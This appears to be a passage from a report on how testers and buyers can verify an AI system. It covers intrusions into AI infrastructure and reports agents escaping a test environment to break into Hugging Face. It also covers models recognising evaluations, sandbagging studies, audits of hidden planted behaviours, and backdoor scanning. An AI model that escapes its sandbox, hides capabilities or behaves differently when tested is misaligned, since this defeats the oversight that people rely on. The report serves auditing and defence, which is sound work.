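The intruders mainly used other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency. They kept processor use to about 60 per cent to make owners less likely to notice. On some machines, Ray showed the graphics chips as idle while the mining software was using them. They also took database passwords. One server gave access to a 240-gigabyte compressed archive of a company's source code, models and datasets.

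Lumelsky and Elbaz write that attackers could have stolen models from some of the machines, but they don't document a theft. A later article in The Next Web says attackers mined the compromised systems for whole repositories of models, which goes further than Oligo's account.

Oligo's researchers began investigating after they noticed Ray in some customers' systems, none of which the campaign had reached. The owners of the affected clusters could have found the problem sooner by scanning their own addresses from outside, reading the intruders' commands in the job history, or measuring chip use with a tool other than Ray.

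Ray's maintainers disputed that this was a flaw in the software, and they say in their guidance that owners must enforce security and isolation outside the cluster. That design is defensible for a closed network, but owners had no corrected version to install. Lumelsky and Elbaz also warn that tools that scan code and settings can't detect such attacks. An auditor who only compared version numbers with a list of known flaws could therefore have passed an exposed cluster.

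### Serving frameworks

Companies also use Ray to run finished models. A machine that serves a model has to hold the weights in memory and receive customers' messages, so an intruder who can run commands on it may be able to read both.

On 17 August 2026 CISA, the US cyber-defence agency, confirmed that attackers were using a different flaw in Ray. The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch* explains that the flaw could let an attacker run commands on a victim's machine without logging in, and could be reached through an ordinary web browser. Federal agencies had until 20 August to install a corrected version of Ray or stop using it. CISA doesn't publish details of such attacks, so it is unclear how widespread these were or how they were discovered.

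An operator could have found the weakness by checking whether it was running a version of Ray older than 2.52.0. That is easy only if the operator knows it has Ray. Field Effect's *CISA flags actively exploited Ray vulnerability* (2026) notes that Ray can be difficult to identify because people often install it as a Python package inside a larger AI environment. The insurer would have to ask the developer for the version number, because the developer runs the serving stack.

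### Stores for weights, logs and documents

Weights, conversation logs and retrieved documents usually sit in ordinary file stores and databases. Anyone with the right password or key can read them without changing them.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face by using a malicious dataset to run code on one of its data-processing machines. They collected credentials there and moved into several internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and more than 17,000 recorded events. The company found no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets. If the models were unchanged, testing them before and after the break-in would have given the same results.

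Hugging Face found the intrusion in its security logs, from a pattern across several alerts that a language model had sorted. Although OpenAI had full access to its own models, it realised that they were responsible only after Hugging Face had announced the breach, according to Reuters, as cited in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026).

Reviewing those records sooner might have shortened it. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day of the week.

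Transfer speed matters particularly for weights because the files are large. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes. A thief could copy it in about 19 minutes over a connection of 1 gigabit per second. Limiting outgoing traffic from that store to 10 megabits per second would stretch the copy to about 31 hours, giving staff a realistic chance to notice and stop it.

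These incidents show that attackers have reached the kinds of systems that store model weights, though none is a confirmed theft of a leading developer's weights. A model's outputs would not have revealed such a theft.

### What security checks can prove

Most of the checks for these risks come from ordinary computer security. The table lists the most that each check can establish if done properly.

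| Check | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Dependency list with hashes | Which exact versions of which packages a system uses | Whether those versions are sound, and whether the list is complete |
| Signed weights | The file hasn't changed since someone with the key signed it | Whether the model was sound at that time, and whether anyone has copied it |
| Build record | Which source code, data and steps produced a release | Faults in the source, the data or the build tools |
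| Access log | Which account read or changed a file, and when | Who was using the account, and any access that bypassed the log |
| Penetration test | An attacker can get in by a particular route | Routes that the testers missed or had no permission to try |

A dependency list would have been useful on the day of the LiteLLM attack. *Offensive Security for AI Systems* (Harguess and Ward, 2025) recommends a wider inventory, called an AI bill of materials, which also covers datasets, models and the places where they run. A company with an up-to-date inventory could have quickly found out whether and where it used LiteLLM.

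A list of packages that also fixes their versions can keep a bad release out. LiteLLM's official container image, a ready-made copy of the software, was not affected by the attack because it used fixed versions. PyPI says a proper lock file has to include hashes as well as names and version numbers, so that the installer can reject a package whose contents have changed.

PyPI also suggests waiting before installing a new release, for example for three days, which would have been long enough to avoid both malicious LiteLLM releases. A fixed delay also holds back urgent repairs, so PyPI advises companies to let security updates through sooner. The delay works partly because other people don't wait. FutureSearch discovered the LiteLLM attack when its own machine crashed. If everyone had waited three days, somebody would have had to find the malware by examining the releases.

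A valid signature on the weights shows that nobody has altered the file since the developer signed it. This rules out tampering on the way to the insurer's server, but not earlier problems. If the developer trains the claims assistant on the dishonest handler's altered archive and then signs the weights, the signature will be valid and the backdoor will still be there. The signature will also be valid on a stolen copy of the file.

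The insurer also has to know whose key it is using, because the person behind the fake Privacy Filter could have signed the malware with their own key. LiteLLM has signed its container images since the attack. It recommends taking the key for checking them from a fixed point in its code history that nobody can alter later, so that an attacker can't make the check succeed by replacing both the image and the key.

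Build records would have exposed the malicious LiteLLM releases, because the attackers uploaded them directly and skipped the project's normal release process. PyPI supports digital attestations, which let users see whether a release came through that process. After the attack, LiteLLM compared 20 earlier packages and 20 container images with the source code that should have produced them, and all matched. Build records give less protection when an attacker has compromised part of the release process itself, because a release built with a compromised tool could have a complete and accurate record that lists the tool.

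Weights are harder to check in this way than code. An auditor can compare a small package with its source in minutes, but repeating a leading model's training would be far too expensive, and the resulting weights might still differ slightly from the originals. The record of how the weights were produced therefore has to come from the original training run, as it does in the AIBoMGen platform.

Access logs are the only check in the table that directly concerns theft, but they can mislead. An intruder with a stolen password may look like an employee doing routine work, so the reviewer has to know what normal use looks like. An intruder with enough control over the machine may also be able to delete the evidence.

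Penetration testers try to break into a system under agreed rules. Harguess and Ward distinguish this from a vulnerability assessment, which looks for known weaknesses without exploiting them. An assessor might check whether the datasets are encrypted, whether the model files are signed and who can retrain the model. A penetration test can show how much damage such weaknesses would allow. But testers usually work on a copy of the system, and they may not be allowed to deceive staff. If the copy sits on a closed network, the test won't reveal whether the real cluster is open to the internet.

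### Who should carry out these checks

A model evaluator could reasonably object that little of this is their job. The attackers in these cases stole passwords, planted malware and mined cryptocurrency, and could have done much the same to a company that had never used AI. Security auditors have long experience of such attacks. An evaluator who specialises in model behaviour would probably do the work less well, and would need access to sensitive servers that a security auditor may already have examined. Each additional person with that access also gives attackers another password to steal.

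Harguess and Ward argue that ordinary security measures, such as access controls and monitoring, are still necessary for AI systems but no longer enough. Many of their reasons concern the model, which can behave unpredictably and whose training data an attacker could poison. Those are good reasons to have evaluators as well as security auditors, but they don't show that evaluators should repeat the auditors' work.

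Dividing the work between security auditors and evaluators is sensible, though both can miss some problems. A security auditor may treat a model file as harmless data, or leave Ray out of the inventory because a research team installed it. If the auditor finds that an intruder could have changed the weights, someone has to decide whether the model is still safe to use. An evaluator could easily miss a backdoor when retesting the model, so restoring a signed copy from before the break-in would be safer.

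Evaluators also run their own systems, such as the test environment that OpenAI's agents escaped. A firm that holds a client's weights, or lets a capable agent run commands during a test, needs a security audit too.

Current government guidance assumes that customers will have to ask their suppliers about much of this. Agencies from eight countries, including the US, the UK, Australia and Japan, issued joint advice, which New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre published on 6 March 2026 as *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*. According to TechInformed, the advice divides the supply chain into training data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and third-party services, and is meant to shape the questions buyers ask vendors. The publication also covers organisations that outsource an entire AI system and supply only the training data, which is close to the insurer's position.

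The insurer could ask the claims assistant's developer which packages the serving stack uses and who approves new versions. It could also ask which accounts can read the weights, who reviews the access log, and whether the last penetration test covered the machines that train and serve the model or only the company's website. The developer could answer all of these questions without giving the insurer the weights. The insurer should ask for the auditor's report as well as the developer's assurances.

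The testing firm can then use that report without repeating the work. It should check that the audit covered the assistant's own machines and find out whether anyone has broken in since. If someone has, the firm needs to know whether the intruder could only read files or could also change them, because its earlier results may not apply to an altered model.

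## Whether the system that was tested is the one people use

An intruder could alter the claims assistant after the firm has tested it, but most changes come from people doing their jobs. A test result applies to one configuration at one time, and a configuration includes much more than the model.

| Part of the system | Who can change it | An ordinary reason to do so |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The developer | A newer release, or another round of fine-tuning |
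| Numerical precision | The developer | Storing each weight in fewer bits saves memory and money |
| System prompt | The insurer's staff | A new rule about courtesy cars |
| Filters | The developer and the insurer | Customers complain that the assistant refuses harmless questions |
| Routing | The developer | One group of servers is too busy |
| Tools | The insurer's engineers | Managers want the assistant to settle larger claims |
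| Retrieved documents | The insurer, and outsiders such as repair garages | New policy wordings and invoices |

A signature on the weights can't show that the server loaded the signed file, or that everything else in the table stayed the same. Changes to some of those other items can matter more than a new model. If the insurer raises the assistant's payment limit from £200 to £5,000, the assistant will make the same mistakes as before, but each one can cost 25 times as much.

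### Faults in the serving stack

In August and early September 2025, three faults in the infrastructure Anthropic uses to serve its Claude models made the models give some customers worse answers. The faults were not in the weights, so inspecting the weights would not have revealed them. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes them in unusual detail.

From 5 August, a routing error sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer inputs. The error affected 0.8 per cent of requests at first. It became more common on 29 August, after a routine change to how Anthropic spread work across its servers, and affected 16 per cent of requests in the worst hour on 31 August. About 30 per cent of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

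The routing was also "sticky", meaning that later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same server as the first. At a misrouting rate of 0.8 per cent, a tester who sent 100 independent requests would have had a 55 per cent chance of reaching a wrong server at least once. If the tester had sent all 100 in one conversation and they had stayed on one server, the chance would have been only 0.8 per cent. A tester whose conversation did go to a wrong server would have seen only degraded answers.

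The risk also depended on where customers bought the model. On Amazon's Bedrock, the error affected 0.18 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests at its peak, and on Google's Vertex AI it stayed below 0.0004 per cent. A firm that tested Sonnet 4 through one of these services would have learned little about what Anthropic's direct customers were getting.

The second fault, a wrong setting introduced on 25 August, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The third came from an attempt to fix an older problem with numerical precision. The new code exposed a hidden bug in a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chips, which sometimes removed the most probable next word from consideration. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the bug could appear or disappear when engineers switched their debugging tools on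 or off.

Anthropic checks new versions with benchmarks, safety evaluations and trial releases to small groups of users, and it gives several reasons why these missed the faults. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so its final score on a task may not fall. The evaluations were noisy, and the three faults produced different symptoms on different platforms at the same time. Privacy rules kept engineers from reading failed conversations unless users had submitted them as feedback. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but nobody immediately connected them with that day's routing change.

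Although Anthropic had the weights, source code and logs, it relied on customers' complaints to learn that something was wrong. It now plans to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems customers use.

### An altered system prompt

On 14 May 2025, at about 3.15 a.m. Pacific time, someone changed the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025) quotes a statement in which xAI called the change unauthorised but didn't name the person responsible. Grok then began making claims about violence against white people in South Africa, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025).

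Users noticed because these claims had nothing to do with their questions, and xAI fixed the problem within hours, as Heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt* reports. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) lists three incidents in 2025 in which a rogue employee or a bad update changed Grok's prompt.

xAI already had a review process for such changes, and whoever edited the prompt got round it. The company promised stricter checks, a monitoring team on duty at all hours and publication of its system prompts, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. Publication lets outsiders criticise the official prompt. It is less useful against unauthorised changes, because someone who can avoid the review can probably avoid publishing the result too.

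The Grok change was also very easy to notice. If an employee at the insurer added a line telling the claims assistant to be a little stricter about theft claims, customers would see only a few more polite refusals. The insurer could catch this without testing the model. Its software could record a hash of the prompt sent with each request, and a reviewer could compare those hashes with the approved prompt's hash. An outside tester would need grey-box access to the deployment to make the same check.

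### How to detect a swapped model from outside

A provider can also replace the whole model. The insurer deals directly with its developer, but many customers go through a company that hosts other people's models or passes requests on. Such a company charges for the model it advertises and saves money if it runs a cheaper one. It may also run the right model at lower numerical precision (quantisation).

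One reply is rarely enough to show that a provider is serving a different model, because language models choose their words partly at random, so even an honest provider's replies vary. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) compared sets of replies instead. The tester sends the same prompts to the provider and to a trusted copy of the model, then works out whether both sets of replies could plausibly have come from the same model.

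The method counts matches. Take a prompt that asks for a one-word decision. The real model answers "approve" 80 per cent of the time and "reject" otherwise, and the substitute answers "approve" 60 per cent of the time. Two replies from the real model match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Two replies from the substitute match with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. One reply from each matches with probability 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56. The distance between the two models is

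0.68 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.56 = 0.08.

If the provider were running the real model, all three probabilities would be 0.68 and the distance would be 0. For longer replies, Gao and colleagues count the positions at which two replies agree. Chance will make the measured distance differ a little from 0, so the tester can shuffle the replies between the two piles many times and see how often a random split produces a distance as large as the measured one. If that hardly ever happens, the provider is probably running something else.

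In simulations with 25 prompts and about 10 replies to each, the test detected alterations such as quantisation and watermarking at a median rate of 77.4 per cent. Gao and colleagues then tried it on 31 endpoints (the addresses where providers offer a particular model) serving four of Meta's open-weight Llama models. In the summer of 2024, 11 of the 31 gave replies that didn't match those from Meta's published weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

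A watermark or a badly implemented setting would also produce a mismatch, so a mismatch doesn't prove that a provider cheated or that its version is worse. The test may also miss an undisclosed change, since it was much weaker at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones.

### Where the comparison fails

A dishonest provider can make substitution much harder to detect. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that the method had almost no power when only a fifth of a provider's replies came from a quantised version. A provider could also recognise well-known benchmark questions and send only those to the real model. Asking the model its name doesn't settle the matter, because the system prompt can give it a false one. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that avoids telltale patterns,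 to make an auditor's queries harder to recognise.

Honest providers also complicate testing because they choose their own temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. Some discourage repetition or add a system prompt, and they often document none of this. A test that ignores these differences will wrongly flag honest providers. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, recalibrated Gao's and Zhu's tests to tolerate such settings. Given 200 requests, neither test ever detected a provider that swapped 10 per cent of its replies.

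The paper's own method does better by looking for individual outliers. It scores each reply by how surprising it would be from the claimed model, adjusts all the scores for the temperature the provider seems to be using, and counts the replies that still stand out. A provider that uses another model for 10 per cent of 200 replies leaves about 20 strange ones, which are easier to find than a slight shift in the average. The method caught this rate of substitution at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 settings. On ordinary honest endpoints, its false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9 per cent.

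The method failed almost completely in one realistic case, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, running on the developer's own platform with default settings. It detected the substitution at most 7 per cent of the time, even with 400 requests and a quarter of the replies swapped. The tester also needs the claimed model's weights to compute the scores, so outsiders can't use this method on a closed model.

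Mei and colleagues want to know whether customers get the model they pay for, so they treat an added system prompt as a nuisance. But in 79 to 99 per cent of audits, their method flagged one provider that documents adding its own system prompt. Such additions matter to a safety tester, because even an honest provider's extra instructions could make earlier test results obsolete.

Cai and colleagues would prefer to check the model through hardware rather than through its replies. Some newer chips have a trusted execution environment, a sealed area that lets an outsider verify which code and weights it is running. In their trial with a small model, using one reduced throughput by less than 3 per cent when 64 requests arrived at once, and by about 15 per cent with a single request. But the provider has to agree to install it, and a provider that swaps models has little reason to agree.

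### What audits of the market have found

Several audits have looked for substitution in services that people use. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, investigated "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers that offer access to leading models in countries where the developers don't sell it. They found 17 such services used in 187 academic papers, and tested 24 endpoints from three of the services in late 2025. Eleven endpoints failed a fingerprint check, which identifies a model from its answers to a set of chosen questions.

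Passing the fingerprint check did not guarantee quality. All three resellers' versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash passed, but they answered about 37 per cent of medical exam questions correctly, against 84 per cent for the official version. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers ran the real model with its reasoning reduced or switched off to save money, but they couldn't confirm this from outside.

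Safety results also changed. Under one published jailbreak, the official Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 on a scale of harmfulness, and the resellers' versions scored about 0.67. A researcher who ran a safety test through a reseller would have reported that Google's model was safer than it was.

Gateways are commercial services that offer many developers' models through one account. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) examined ten of them in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, training classifiers to recognise each model's replies. When they requested GPT-5 directly from OpenAI, the classifier recognised 97 per cent of the replies as GPT-5. When they requested it through the gateways, the figure ranged from 13 to 97 per cent. They describe this only as a sign of possible model substitution, because they couldn't see where the gateways sent the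 requests.

These results don't show how common substitution is in general. Shadow APIs are an especially doubtful part of the market, and Zhang and colleagues chose three popular ones. Their tools also make mistakes. In a trial with swaps they arranged themselves, the equality test missed 18.67 per cent of the swaps and wrongly flagged 4.67 per cent of the honest cases. Still, the audits give testing firms a good reason to use the same account, supplier and settings as the customer whose system they are testing.

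### Checking for changes over time

The insurer has an easier problem than these auditors. It mainly needs to know whether the model behind the assistant is the one the firm tested. It can check this, even for a closed model, by comparing the assistant's current replies with those from the week of the test.

Chauvin and colleagues found a very cheap way to make the comparison. A model gives every possible next token a score. At temperature *T*, the odds of one token over another are

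exp(difference in their scores / *T*).

The method looks for prompts on which two tokens tie for the highest score, so that the model produces each about half the time. If an update raises one token's score by 0.01, the odds at a temperature of 1 become about 1.01 to 1, and a tester would need well over 100,000 replies to notice the change. At a temperature of 0.001, the odds become e¹⁰ to 1, or about 22,000 to 1. The model now almost always produces the same token, and a tester can notice the change from a handful of replies.

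Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 commercial endpoints in this way for 23 days, with up to five prompts per endpoint and three replies to each prompt a day. They found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them, in which the company had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different one. Checking an endpoint every hour would cost about $0.52 a year. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) showed that if the provider also reveals token probabilities, a tester can use one token of output to detect even a single step of fine-tuning.

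This is one of the best arguments for testing through the interface. Someone who inspected the weights of all 53 models on the first day would have missed the eight later changes. Anyone with a customer account could have detected them by repeating queries.

The method might not react to a new document in the insurer's store, though, because the document affects only the questions that retrieve it. It is also poor at finding faults that affect few requests. If 0.8 per cent of requests went to a wrong server, as in the early weeks of Anthropic's routing fault, a tester collecting 15 independent replies a day would have only an 11 per cent chance each day of reaching one. An alarm shows only that something changed, so the insurer would then have to ask the developer what it was or repeat the original tests.

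### Models that recognise a test

An unchanged model can also behave differently in use than in testing, because it detects when someone is testing it. Repeating the queries helps little if the model detects that the repeats are tests too.

Recent models can tell, at least to some extent, whether they are being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which leading models read transcripts and judged, far better than chance, whether each came from a test or real use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) looked for the same distinction in the activations of six models, using a linear probe (a simple classifier) trained on each. Given one test prompt and one ordinary prompt, the probe picked out the test prompt more than 70 per cent of the time in every model, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

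Those figures are for the best-performing layer of each model. Test prompts may also differ from ordinary ones in style or subject, and a probe could be detecting those differences. As with other classifiers of this kind, the result does not show that the models act on the difference between test and ordinary prompts.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and some mention there that they may be in a test. Counting these remarks gives a minimum for evaluation awareness, because a model can recognise a test without writing that down. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all reported evaluation awareness in their own models. But *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* points out that developers measure it in different ways, sometimes by what a model represents internally and sometimes by what it says or does. Their figures therefore don't give a single rate of unstated awareness.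 A model may also have recognised tests often even if its system card (the developer's published report on it) records few remarks about being tested.

To study unstated awareness, researchers need cases in which they know whether a model thinks it is being tested. One approach uses a model organism trained to add type hints (short notes about the kind of data a program handles) to its code when it thinks a task is a test. If the hints appear but the written reasoning doesn't mention a test, the model has shown unstated awareness. Such cases help researchers develop detection methods, but they can't show how often ordinary models recognize tests without saying so, because researchers trained this model to add the hints.

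Studies disagree about how much awareness changes behaviour. The ones that *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* reviews found, among other things, that:

- adding or removing remarks about being tested in a model's reasoning changed how often it took covert actions (2025);
- strengthening or weakening the internal signal changed safety-related behaviour, by different amounts and in different directions in different models (2025);
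- models that mentioned a test often behaved more safely (2026);
- adding or removing such remarks had at most a small effect on the answers of open-weight reasoning models (2026).

The first and last findings concern different models and different behaviour, so they don't necessarily conflict. The last is also less reassuring than it looks, because another 2026 study in the same review suggests that what models learn about evaluations in training can make them behave more safely even when they never mention a test. If so, editing the remarks would have little effect, because the safer behaviour would come from training rather than from the remarks.

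For the claims assistant, even a moderate chance of recognition would make a clean result much weaker evidence. Suppose the firm thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the assistant has a serious fault, and its test catches such faults 95 per cent of the time. A clean result lowers that chance to about 0.6 per cent. But if a faulty assistant had an even chance of recognising the whole test and behaving well throughout, the same result would lower it only to about 5.5 per cent. More queries of the same kind would hardly help. Even if the firm sent enough to catch every fault in an assistant that didn't recognise the test, the figure would fall only to 5.3 per cent. This is the earlier problem of behaviour that is rarer in tests than in use, except that it can arise without anyone planting a trigger.

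A bad test result can also mislead, because test awareness doesn't change every model's behavior in the same direction. A model that treats a scenario as a game might do something it wouldn't do to a real customer.

The firm can make its tests harder for the assistant to recognize by building them from real claims with the names changed and sending them through the normal channel at a normal pace. It should avoid artificial scenarios in which the only interesting choice is whether to misbehave. Realistic tests are more difficult to build for an assistant that can make payments, because the firm has to either imitate the payments system convincingly or risk real money.

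The insurer can also check the test results against the assistant's later decisions on real claims. Reviewers could take a random sample of those claims, work out the right decisions, and compare the assistant's error rate with its rate on similar test claims. If it wrongly approved 1 per cent of the test claims and 4 per cent of the real ones, the test didn't represent real use, whether because the assistant recognised the test or because someone had changed the system. The reviewers would need the insurer's records but not the model's weights, and they would find the errors only after the insurer had paid the claims.

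## Whether looking inside a model finds more than questioning it

The testing firm wants to find the claims assistant's errors before the insurer pays for them, so it may ask the developer for access to the model's internals. That access is worth having only if it reveals more than skilled questioning does.

### How testers look inside

Gradient-guided search looks for an input that produces a chosen answer, such as "approve". The tester starts with an ordinary claim and uses gradients to estimate how changing the numbers that represent each word would affect the probability of that answer. A program then swaps in words whose numbers come close to the most promising changes, measures their actual effect, keeps the best version and repeats. The result can be a string of words that nobody would think to type.

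Like other searches that build on near misses, this one helps little if the dishonest claims handler's rule responds only to one exact expression.

A probe usually multiplies each of a model's activations by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Suppose a probe for deception uses two activations, with weights of 2 and −1 and a threshold of 3. Activations of 3 and 1 give a total of 5, so the probe flags the answer, while activations of 1 and 1 give 1, so it doesn't. A probe could catch a lie that reads exactly like an honest answer, if the model represents the difference. But the tester has to choose the weights using examples of honest and deceptive answers, and may have no examples of a flaw that nobody has discovered.

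Sparse autoencoders don't need labelled examples. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to describe a model's activations as a combination of "features", only a few of which are active at once. If **a** stands for the activations, **â** for the reconstruction and *f*₁ to *f*ₘ for the strengths of the features, training minimises

‖**a** − **â**‖² + λ(*f*₁ + … + *f*ₘ).

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises using many features. Researchers then name each feature based on the texts that activate it, such as "criticism of regulation". An unexpected feature can lead the tester to a question they wouldn't have thought of.

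Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, trained sparse autoencoders on the differences between a model's activations before and after fine-tuning. The model was very small, with 360 million parameters, and fine-tuning had taught it to write insecure database code after a trigger. The best feature was active on a quarter of the prompts that contained the trigger and on none of the prompts without it.

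That quarter was the most the measure allowed, because Kumar counted a feature as active only on the top 5 per cent of 2,500 samples, which is 125, and 500 of the samples contained the trigger. So the figure doesn't mean that the method would miss three triggers in four. The more serious problem is that Kumar picked the best of several thousand features by checking them against a list of which prompts had the trigger, which an auditor wouldn't have.

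Finding a feature that responds to a trigger may also not be enough to disable the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models that switched language after a trigger. It found features that separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but those features did not necessarily control the switch.

### Testing a model by training it

Testers can also fine-tune a copy of the model and see how it changes. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, trained models on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour but allowed only a small, random share of the trainable weights to change. They expected a model that already had the behaviour to need less retraining than one that had to learn it. They compared

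*R* = score after limited training / score after full training.

They tried this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model that sometimes pretends to have run code. Other researchers had needed a large automated search to find prompts that caused this, and that search found none that made the model lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. When 5 per cent of the trainable weights could change, *R* was 0.64 for pretending to run code and 0.00 for the other two behaviours.

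Kane and colleagues also built five models with hidden flaws and a clean counterpart for each. Ten prompting attacks couldn't distinguish the flawed models from the clean ones, but limited fine-tuning did so in all five pairs. Without a clean model for comparison, the researchers could still use fine-tuning to identify which of five flaws a model had in four of the five cases.

The auditor must guess the behaviour but doesn't need to know the trigger. If the firm suspected unjustified approvals, it could train a copy of the claims assistant on examples of them and see whether the copy learned them suspiciously fast. It would need a baseline speed for comparison. A developer could allow such a test through a fine-tuning service without handing over the weights. Kane and colleagues haven't compared their method with others in a realistic audit.

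Fine-tuning can also show whether a developer has removed a dangerous ability or only suppressed it. Che, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), using "tampering attacks", which change a model's weights or activations instead of its input. They found that tampering could easily undo even defences designed to resist it, and released 64 models for further study. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2026) reports that the tampering results also helped to predict how badly a model could fail under attacks through its inputs.

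Tampering with a model is a useful test even when its weights stay on the developer's servers. An ability that returns after a little training is still in the model, and somebody may eventually find a prompt that reaches it. The test tends to overstate the risk from customers who can only send prompts, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can tamper with it just as the tester does.

### AuditBench

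*AuditBench* is the broadest direct comparison of white-box and black-box tools covered here. It uses 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours. For example, some models flattered every user, while others made up citations about AI safety or favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways and used two methods to train the models not to confess it, which gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

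The auditor was an AI agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model in every test, and in most it also had one extra tool. At the end of each test it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and it succeeded if any of them was right. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each model with each of 13 sets of tools, which came to 896 runs per set.

| What the agent could use besides chat | Successful runs |
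|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion | 34.5–35.0% |
| Prefilling, with a second model writing the prompts | 51.6% |
| User sampling, with a second model writing the prompts | 53.2% |
| Text completion, with a second model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

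Three techniques can bring out things that a model has learned not to say as an assistant. Prefilling means writing the first words of the model's reply and letting it continue. In user sampling, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own. In text completion, the model continues a piece of text without the chat format.

The five white-box tools, which included sparse autoencoders and steering, helped on some models and hurt on others. Even on the models where they helped most, they did worse than the best black-box tools. They could still help a lot in particular cases. On one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the agent found the scepticism in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, whose features pointed to the subject. With each of two assisted black-box tools, the agent found it in 15 of 16 runs on the same model.

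These results support testing without the weights, but not through an ordinary chat window. Many public chat interfaces don't offer prefilling or raw text completion. Even the agent with no extra tools could write the model's system prompt, which the insurer's customers can't do. A firm with only a customer account would therefore have less access than the weakest auditor in the table. It could reasonably ask the developer for an interface that allows all of these techniques, since none of them exposes the weights.

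*AuditBench*'s success rates also don't show how often these tools would lead an auditor to report a problem in a sound model, which matters to anyone deciding whether to launch a product. All 56 models had a planted behaviour, and the agent's task was to find it.

### Models that hide what they can do

A model is sandbagging if it performs worse on a test than it could. Suppose the firm tests whether the claims assistant could help a fraudster forge repair invoices, and the assistant produces poor ones. It may lack the ability or it may be sandbagging, and the invoices would look equally poor either way.

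The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, set up a contest to see whether auditors could tell the difference (Taylor, Black and colleagues, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, 2025). A red team prepared five models. Two did badly on some tests unless the prompt contained a password, and the other three were benign. To confuse the auditors, the red team also gave some of the models odd habits, such as piling up double negatives. A blue team that didn't know which models were which had 160 person-hours to examine them. It could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes to detect deception, but it couldn't train the models.

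The blue team classified one of the five models correctly. It missed one sandbagging model and accused all three benign ones of sandbagging. It then had another 80 person-hours and could also fine-tune the models. This time it caught the sandbagging model it had missed, but it got only two of the five right, the same score it would have got by accusing every model.

The sandbagging models were especially hard to catch through queries because the red team had trained them to imitate a weaker model, including the kinds of mistakes it makes. The probes did better and correctly indicated deception in one of these models, but the odd habits also caused false alarms. The blue team found the probes' results hard to interpret and didn't know how far to trust them.

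Training worked much better at restoring the hidden ability. After one correct demonstration of a test question, both sandbagging models performed at their full level. But some benign models improved too, perhaps because the example showed them what kind of answer the test required. An improvement therefore didn't prove that a model had been hiding anything.

A developer who wants to know how dangerous a model could be may not need that proof, because they can train the model on a few correct answers and measure the result. Taylor and colleagues recommend this for now, although models that hide their abilities for their own reasons might resist the training better than models with a password. Their study used only ten models, including those in a practice game, and one blue team, so they can't estimate how often any of the methods would work.

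This is better evidence for deeper access than *AuditBench* provides, but it mainly supports letting auditors fine-tune the models, which helped them more than reading the models' activations did.

### Scanning a model for backdoors

Someone who checks a downloaded model for a backdoor usually knows neither the trigger nor what it does. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that Microsoft researchers designed for this situation. The scanner exploits language models' tendency to memorise some of their training data. The poisoned models the researchers examined reproduced poisoned examples more readily than clean ones.

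1. The scanner gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and collects 510 pieces of text, varying how the model chooses its words.
2. It looks for fragments that keep recurring in those texts, since one of them may contain the trigger.
3. It puts each fragment in front of ordinary questions and scores the effect on the model.
4. It tries the ten highest-ranking fragments and reports a backdoor if any of them changes the answers enough.

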